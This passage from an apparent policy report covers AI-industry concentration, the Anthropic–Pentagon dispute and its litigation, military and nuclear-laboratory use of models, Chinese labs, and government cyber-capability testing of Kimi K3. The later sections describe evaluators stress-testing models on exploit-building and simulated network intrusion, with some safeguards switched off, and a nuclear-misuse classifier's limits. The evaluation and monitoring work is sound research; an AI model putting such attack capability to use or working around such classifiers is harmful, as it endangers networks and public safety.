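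|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (majority) and the co-founders |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Oman Investment Authority, the Saudi state company Humain | Elon Musk |

The exact terms of most of these investments are private. One exception is a Mubadala company's 2024 purchase of non-voting Anthropic shares, worth about $500 million, from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Even with ordinary voting shares, these investors couldn't outvote the people in the right-hand column, and there is no public sign that a Gulf fund has a seat on any of the three boards.

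American law encourages the funds to stay passive. The government can review a small foreign investment in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, a role in important decisions, or access to technical information that isn't public. A fund that accepts only a financial return avoids much of that scrutiny.

The funds probably have more influence than their formal rights suggest, because the labs may want more money later. In a 2025 memo to staff, which *Wired* published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf states some soft power over the company, but he also thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without their capital. The UAE can also offer land and energy. MGX helped to fund Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, and OpenAI is a partner in a large site in Abu Dhabi. The US government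 has some control over that site because it licenses the export of the chips.

Backing several labs gives MGX a return whichever of them leads. It also makes MGX less likely to try to help one lab in ways that hurt another, as Microsoft might once have done for OpenAI.

### How researchers move and what they are offered

The best public figures on movement between labs come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, and date from May 2025. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. These ratios exaggerate Anthropic's appeal somewhat, because it was smaller than its rivals and had fewer people who could leave. About 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

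Offers rose sharply that summer. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and *The New York Times* reported that Meta hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. Those offers were exceptional, but *The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 at an average of about $1.5 million per employee.

By 2026 the labs were also competing with investors for researchers. Goldie and Mirhoseini turned down large offers, and their company was worth $4 billion within months. Discovery Loop's first round works out at $300 million per founder, though the money belongs to the company and will presumably go mostly on compute. Anthropic's and SpaceX's stock-market listings may lead to more departures, since staff who can sell their shares have less reason to stay.

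Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the latest year alone. This means that for every 100 who moved in 2017, about 11 moved in the latest year, down from about 55 the year before.

The definition makes the finding less dramatic than it sounds. The finding concerns how many people move to the United States, not how many work there, and the country still has more AI researchers than any other. "Researchers and developers" also includes far more people than the few thousand who train frontier models. Counts like this usually depend on published papers and online profiles, which people update late, so the figure for the latest year may improve as more data comes in. Those who have already come tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 leading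 Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still in the country in 2025.

A lasting fall in arrivals would still hurt American labs eventually, because many of their researchers came from abroad as students. It wouldn't necessarily help other countries much. Woodward and Rogoyski say most governments can't control where talented people work. China is unusual in trying, and has restricted travel by some of its AI researchers.

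### Whether departures spread capability

Researchers who leave frontier labs take their knowledge to new organisations, but this reduces concentration less than it might because many of the same people and investors are involved. Dean invested in Periodic, then founded a Google-backed company that plans to enter the same field. Barret Zoph, who ran post-training at OpenAI before Fedus, left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab and returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with two of his colleagues. Nvidia has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic, Periodic and Ricursive, and sells chips to most of the field.

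There is also evidence that expertise is spreading more widely. Periodic hired the superconductor researcher Eric Toberer and people from Databricks and Samsung, according to SiliconANGLE (2025) and Bort. Each week a staff member gives colleagues a graduate-level lecture in their own field, so physicists who have never worked at a frontier lab are learning how to train models. Ricursive has gone further by publishing Ripple and much of how it was built, including a change that didn't work. Periodic's experimental data, by contrast, are private, and Contrary Research considers them its best protection against competitors.

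Three kinds of data would help answer the question, which headlines about resignations can't settle. The first is where the start-ups' technical staff come from after two or three years, and how many of them later join employers outside the network. If most had never worked at a frontier lab, the knowledge would be spreading. The second is what happens to the companies, because a start-up that a lab buys, or whose founders go back, has extended the lab's reach more than it has reduced it. The third, and most informative, would be a result like Ripple from a team with no former frontier researchers, working only from what others have published. Collins found no such case among his laser builders.

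At present the start-ups seem to spread technical ability more than control. A chip designer can download Ripple without asking permission, but a company that wants to train a successor to Ripple will probably need Nvidia's chips, a hyperscaler's data centre and investors who already own part of a frontier lab.

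## AI companies in US defence and the nuclear weapons laboratories

The US government trains no frontier models, so its armed forces and nuclear weapons laboratories get them from the same few companies as everyone else. In February 2026 one of those companies, Anthropic, refused to let the military use its model Claude for two purposes. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, blacklisted the company. The Pentagon then spent seven months replacing Claude, which it was still using in a war with Iran.

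### The contract and the two uses Anthropic excluded

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other suppliers' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

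Anthropic gave these customers looser terms than it gave the public. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it off after delivering it.

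In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

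The Pentagon had no plans to use AI for either excluded purpose, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The argument was over who could rule those uses out. The word "lawful" does not exclude fully autonomous weapons, because no American statute bans them. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change that policy. Agencies can also buy many kinds of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into profiles of millions of people. Anthropic told the Pentagon that existing law was not written with such abilities in mind.

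### The designation and OpenAI's agreement

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's abilities, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that the military needs a product that the first would label too dangerous to use.

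Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March.

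Other officials did not treat Anthropic as a saboteur. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA and NASA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. In its June export order, the Commerce Department treated the company's newest models as too valuable to let foreigners use.

OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models on the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the ban. Sam Altman had just said publicly that he shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI accepted the wording about all lawful purposes, and the contract referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company kept its models in the cloud, under its own safeguards, and assigned staff with security clearances to the work. After criticism, it added a sentence against intentional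 domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the announcement had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". That seems too harsh, because a supplier that runs the model can block a request, while Anthropic could rely only on its contract. But OpenAI's limit on weapons applied where law or policy already required human control, so it added less to existing rules than Anthropic's would have. OpenAI maintained that its contract locked in those rules as they stood when it signed.

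### Where the litigation stands

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March. The law firm A&O Shearman advised contractors to follow both cases, because a victory for Anthropic in one would not remove their duties under the other designation.

| | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
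|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |
| Practical effect | Agencies may not enforce the government-wide ban, and military contractors may deal with Anthropic | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work |
| Latest position | Still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

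Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no prior hearing. The written case for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no means of doing so, the government's lawyers argued that it might instead sabotage a future update. They also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, which left only the claim that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

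The appeals court gave that claim much more weight. Its majority found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the two judges thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer had spoken of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios (2026), in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated a contractor's open enforcement of its terms as a supply-chain risk.

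The wording of the two laws probably explains part of the difference. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers the same risk from "any person". Lin did not think an American company that openly disagreed with its customer fitted the description in section 3252. The appeals court was also reluctant to manage military purchases in wartime. When it declined in April to suspend the designation, it weighed that concern against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, MeriTalk reported.

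The rulings conflict less in practice than the headlines suggest. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and the appeals court did not revive Hegseth's order to contractors. The case remained open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's directors. A jet engine maker does not choose how the military uses its engines. Contractual limits also need someone to interpret them, and an officer deciding at night whether a search of intercepted messages counts as mass surveillance can't wait for a company's lawyers. Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders telling him in December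 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a supplier may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful uses of it.

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. The maker of a product usually knows best where it fails. An engine maker also sets limits on temperature and running hours, and doing so gives it no command over the air force. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. On this account, Anthropic was declining to sell something, as a business generally may.

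The engineering argument supports limits on weapons better than limits on surveillance. Whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer is a technical question, and the answer may change with the next model. The limit on surveillance depends more on a view of what a government should do to its own citizens. An AI company has no special expertise on that question, though it can still refuse to take part. Both sides' best arguments support the same modest outcome, in which the Pentagon buys from someone else. Neither side's arguments justify making a shipbuilder stop using Claude in its accounts department, which Hegseth's February order would have required.

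### Maven and the war with Iran

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone footage automatically. Google worked on it but let its contract lapse after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir built the current Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, video and intelligence reports on a shared map and helps staff move a possible target through the steps towards a strike. Claude sorted and summarised information in the system but, according to Scientific American, could not fire weapons.

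The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the ban. Maven helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). McNamee cites a *Washington Post* report that the system, which included Claude, suggested targets and ranked them by priority. The *Post* relied on unnamed sources, but officials have since confirmed the main point. In March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, discussed how long it would take to replace the Anthropic products used in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

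Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If those 50 people worked eight hours every day, the work has fallen from 5,600 hours to four, which leaves about 14 seconds for each strike. Sankar sells the system and is one of the technology executives whom the Army commissioned in 2025, so his figures call for some caution. He insists that AI does not pick the targets, and other people may check them before and after the planning, but 14 seconds would seldom be enough for the planner to notice a mistake.

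One American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. *Newsweek* describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

These explanations are compatible. If a database still listed the building as military, a human analyst and a language model would both have repeated the error. AI could have made things worse by presenting an old record as a confident summary, or by speeding up the work so much that nobody looked at a recent picture. It could also have played no part in this strike. Investigators could probably settle much of this from the system's logs, which should show the records on the screen, anything Claude wrote about the site, and how long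 each reviewer spent on it.

Anthropic cannot do that itself. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role Claude had, if any. His statement is consistent with Lin's finding that the company cannot see the military's prompts. This is a weakness in Anthropic's position, because a supplier that cannot see how customers use its model has to trust them to respect its limits.

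### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, three of which work mainly on nuclear weapons. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to combine these laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models on one platform. AI agents would propose experiments, run simulations and, in some places, direct robotic equipment. The data include decades of results from accelerators, reactors and fusion machines, and companies have never seen some of these results. The order's priorities include nuclear fission and fusion, critical materials, biotechnology, semiconductors and quantum information.

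The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years, which implies growth of about 7% a year. There is no agreed way to measure research productivity or impact, so it will be hard to tell whether the programme has succeeded.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four of the five large American frontier developers, were among the 24 organisations that signed agreements in December 2025. Meta, the fifth, did not sign. The other signatories included the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras; the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; and Palantir, Periodic Labs and Radical AI. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which record the parties' intentions but do not by themselves transfer data or money. Google DeepMind offered scientists at all 17 laboratories its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini agents that suggests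 hypotheses, and planned to add AlphaEvolve.

The laboratories need the companies partly because they lack the hardware. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, topped the world supercomputer ranking in 2025. It has about 44,500 AMD processors, each roughly equal to an H100 for AI work, which gives it about 2.5% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of that year. This comparison greatly understates El Capitan's performance at the high-precision arithmetic that weapons simulations need. A planned machine at Argonne National Laboratory, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer processors, would narrow the gap, but the Department of Energy is building it with Nvidia and Oracle.

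In return, the department can offer the companies places to build. In 2025 it chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private data centres and new power plants. These sites already have land and some energy infrastructure, both of which AI developers struggle to find.

### Models at the weapons laboratories

Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives in US weapons, and Sandia designs most of the other parts. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the laboratories use simulations, old test records and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to judge whether the ageing stockpile still works. Much of that work is reading and writing code and searching technical documents, which language models do well.

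OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for staff at all three laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. The laboratory therefore runs a copy of the model on its own machine, and OpenAI cannot see what scientists ask or switch the model off remotely. Venado has about 2,560 H100-generation processors, which is plenty to run a model but far too few to train a frontier one.

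OpenAI's list of intended uses covered basic physics, disease research, cybersecurity and the power grid. It also included reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI staff with security clearances would advise on this nuclear work. In July 2025, Livermore made a commercial version of Claude available to about 10,000 scientists and other staff for research in fields including nuclear deterrence, energy security and materials.

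Neither arrangement gives a model any part in launching weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The more realistic worry is that a model makes a mistake in a simulation code and nobody notices, because the United States no longer tests the weapons that the code describes.

There are few published measurements of how much the models help. In 2025 Brian Spears, a Livermore physicist, used GPT-5 to build a simplified model of how burning spreads through fusion fuel, and by his own estimate it cut months of work to hours. Livermore's best-known forecast came from a specialised system that combined simulations with deep learning. It gave a 74% chance of ignition for the December 2022 experiment, which became the first fusion shot to release more energy than the lasers delivered.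 The forecast was useful to the people planning the shot, but one success is weak evidence of the system's accuracy, because it is only about one and a half times as likely under a 74% forecast as under a coin toss.

An anecdote from a Pentagon official suggests that the government's own systems often limit its use of AI. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the official said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect the model to email.

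The February ban also affected nuclear work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, told its teams to pause projects that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, turned down a request to authorise Claude. Lin suspended the government-wide ban on 26 March, and in August she found the Energy Department's and the commission's orders unlawful.

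### Detecting dangerous nuclear questions

Until those orders, Anthropic and the NNSA had worked closely to identify which questions to Claude would help someone build a nuclear bomb. Anthropic could see the questions but could not reliably judge them alone, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and the NNSA, which had that knowledge, did not see the conversations.

NNSA specialists began testing Claude in 2024 and then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about power stations, medicine or history. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on more than 300 artificial questions, so that it did not have to hand over users' conversations. In August 2025 it reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous questions and raised no false alarms, with an overall accuracy of about 96%.

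Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test questions were dangerous. In ordinary use almost none are, so false alarms matter far more than they did in the test. The test produced no false alarms on about 80 harmless questions, but a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of 3 or 4%. Even at 1%, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 10,000 false alerts, and a handful of real ones might be missed among them. When Anthropic ran the classifier on actual conversations, it flagged some harmless ones, especially when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news. A second system that looked at several conversations together helped to identify these as harmless.

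The classifier covers only Claude, though Anthropic offered the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Any of them could build a similar classifier, but they would need the NNSA or a comparable agency to tell them what to look for, because in nuclear weapons, unlike in cryptography, the government still knows more than AI companies do.

### How much each side depends on the other

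Michael admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by becoming "solely reliant on one model". Alternatives existed from the first day of the ban, but moving to them was slow. The Pentagon had connected Claude to many systems, and each replacement had to pass security reviews before handling classified data. Scientific American pointed out that staff who had spent months learning where Claude tends to go wrong also had to learn how a new model behaves.

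The Pentagon had given its departments 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, to stop using Anthropic's products. On 10 September, Michael said the move was about 90% complete and that Maven had finished months earlier. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). Sankar said the change had no operational effect, and Michael reported that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men had reasons to present the switch as easy, but there is no public evidence that it disrupted operations.

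By October the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. It could lose any one supplier and still buy from at least two frontier labs. That protects it well against a bankruptcy or a single company's refusal, but would protect it less if the companies all refused the same thing. OpenAI's Sam Altman shares Anthropic's two limits in principle, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also launches most American military satellites, so a dispute with xAI would be harder to keep from spreading to satellite launches.

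Smaller companies have gained from the search for alternatives. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and rich investors suddenly began calling defence start-ups. These start-ups may help the Pentagon switch between models, but few could train a substitute for Claude.

AI companies earn little directly from defence contracts. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about a third of 1% of its annualised revenue in early 2026. It stood to lose much more from other customers. Anthropic told the court that if the measures took effect, its sales to defence contractors and related clients would fall by 50 to 100%, and it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government's power over an AI company therefore comes mostly from its influence over the company's other customers. Lin's ruling removed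 much of that power in this case, at least while it stands.

The AI companies also gain less data than one might expect, because the Pentagon's prompts and questions to the model at Los Alamos stay on government networks. They do get feedback from experts. In February 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own research problems and reporting where the models failed. Company staff with security clearances learn what the government needs, and a company whose model passes one security review will probably find the next one easier.

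The government's best protection against a supplier that withdraws is to have its own copy of the model. Anthropic could not have recalled the versions of Claude already on classified networks, just as OpenAI can't recall its model from Venado. But a copy doesn't improve after it is delivered, so within a year it is likely to be well behind the frontier, and the supplier can decide whether to provide the next version. The Pentagon could run or modify an open-weight model without permission, but it would still depend on someone to train better ones.

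## China: state-linked labs and open-weight models

The Pentagon can protect itself against a supplier's withdrawal by running open-weight models, but most of the best ones come from China, its main rival. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) have all published models that nobody can recall. These releases probably do more than any law to stop a few American companies from being the only ones with a new capability. Whether the labs keep publishing them depends on their commercial interests and on the Chinese government, which has several ways to influence them.

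### How the state is linked to five leading developers

Zhipu has the clearest financial link to the state. It grew out of Tsinghua, a public university in Beijing, in 2019. In March 2025, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into it. Chinese cities compete for technology companies and usually want offices, jobs and tax revenue in return, so these investments don't show that the central government directs Zhipu's research. The US government put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, alleging that it had helped modernise China's military, and Zhipu denied the allegation.

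DeepSeek and Moonshot grew mainly on private money. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) states that DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Alibaba bought about 36% of Moonshot in 2024.

Alibaba is a listed company. In 2023 a government-backed fund took a 1% stake in one of its media subsidiaries, but that subsidiary doesn't develop Alibaba's Qwen models. Regulators have far more power over Alibaba than the stake suggests. They stopped the stock-market listing of its financial affiliate, Ant, in 2020 and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021.

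Huawei says its employees own it through a scheme run by the company's trade union, but some outside scholars doubt that this gives them any control. Its links to the state are mostly loans, subsidies and sales. *The Wall Street Journal* estimated in 2019 that Huawei had received up to $75 billion in state support, a figure the company disputed. Its customers include China's state-owned telecoms operators. Huawei trains its own models, but its AI chips matter more to other Chinese labs, because American export controls limit what Nvidia can sell them. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told Alibaba and other companies to stop buying one of the Nvidia chips still available. That pushed them towards Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

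Every company in China has some links to the state. Communist Party members can form a branch inside any firm, and the firm has to accommodate it. A 2017 law requires organisations to help with intelligence work. Since 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

Officials have also restricted travel. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits make it harder for staff to take their knowledge to a foreign lab.

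These links don't make the five companies part of the state. The US and Chinese governments both rely on private labs, and OpenAI has a closer documented relationship with the Pentagon than Moonshot has with the Chinese military. The bigger difference is that a US company can challenge its government in court. Anthropic did so, and a court struck down one of the measures against it. A Chinese lab has little prospect of doing the same, so an informal request from Beijing probably has more influence than the ownership figures suggest.

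### Military-civil fusion and the army's purchasing records

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of bringing its civilian and defence industries closer. Deng Xiaoping began in 1978 by encouraging state arms makers to produce civilian goods. The present policy dates from 2007 and mainly aims to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA) draw on civilian technology. It also opens some defence contracts to civilian companies, in the hope that competition will make the state arms makers more efficient. Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy, although officials now use the term less often in public.

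Purchasing records are better evidence of which Chinese technology companies work for the army than the military-civil fusion policy, which American officials sometimes treat as proof that any of them does. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked some of the results by hand. They counted a contract as AI-related if it supported AI or autonomous technology, so the sample includes drones, simulators and logistics systems as well as language models.

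Altogether 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers classified the 338 that won two or more, crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations where they could identify them. They called a company a nontraditional vendor if it did not report state ownership on its website. (The first two figures for state-owned enterprises below are calculated from the study's other numbers.)

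| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total value, where stated | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. State-owned enterprises won 63% of the money, and 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned or research institutions tied to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts. The only nontraditional vendor to win 20 or more was iFlytek Digital, a speech and language company whose owners included executives of the better-known iFlytek.

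Newer companies sometimes supply more than software. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA a complete combat drone, a product that had almost always come from state arms makers. Some civilian universities with no prominent military ties also won contracts for work such as drone swarm navigation.

The study gives a good picture of ordinary contracts, but it omits classified purchases, which probably include the most sensitive AI work. The contracts with stated values add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. McFaul and colleagues also did not categorise the 1,222 organisations that won a single contract, which together received more than a quarter of the stated contract value. Many companies that report no state ownership almost certainly have indirect ties to the state. Award notices don't show whether a product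 worked or whether soldiers used it. A companion study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, *China's Military AI Wish List*, looks at thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years. The requests show only what the PLA wanted, which included AI to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources.

The leading suppliers in these records are mostly defence groups, universities, drone makers and software contractors rather than frontier labs. But the records could miss the PLA's use of frontier models. They stop in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous, and a military unit can download an open-weight model without buying anything from the lab that made it. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. The contract for such work would usually go to whichever company installs the model.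 DeepSeek might not know about the work and no longer controls the copy, which is also the case when a foreign army downloads the model.

### Why open-weight models reduce concentration

Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot now compete with OpenAI and Anthropic by publishing their models' parameters. Any cloud company can offer a model released this way, and competition forces hosts to keep prices near the cost of running it. Users can also modify the model or keep it on their own machines, whereas a customer of a closed model can use it only as long as the developer allows.

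Chinese labs have practical reasons to publish their model weights. They have less compute for serving users around the world, and many foreign customers would rather run a Chinese model locally than send their data to China. A free model also attracts developers who may later pay for other products.

Running a large open-weight model still takes a lot of hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski put Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, or 18 if compressed to half a byte each. Few individuals own that many, but a company or a criminal group can afford to rent 35 H100s for about $100 an hour, at $3 each. Training a successor costs far more, so open weights spread the use of frontier models much more widely than the ability to build them.

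### The British and American assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's hacking ability before that date. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets partial credit for intermediate stages. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20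 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Much higher |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 |

For these scores, the evaluators switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so the ordinary versions would have refused more often. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. On The Last Ones, the evaluators gave each model initial access to a network that had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way through. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the evaluators could run only a few of their usual tests, and the model's overall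 cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone.

A single success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 10%, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, and 22 attempts have a 90% chance. On a real network, each failure might alert someone, which would make the model considerably less useful against a company that monitors its systems.

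TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot published the model's parameters under a custom licence. The licence can deter legitimate businesses from some uses but is unlikely to deter criminals.

### Removing cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its next model less dangerous before release by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's October 2026 report *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

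Moonshot therefore gave up about 10 points of a 58-point improvement. The result fits Anthropic's explanation that its models became good at hacking because they became good at coding and reasoning. If that explanation is right, a developer can't remove most of the hacking skill without also making the model worse at ordinary programming. Moonshot published the parameters on 4 November, so someone with the right data could train the model on the missing material. Filtering is still worthwhile, since the lab loses fairly little and misuse becomes somewhat harder, but it is a much weaker control than withholding the model.

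### What a lag of some months allows

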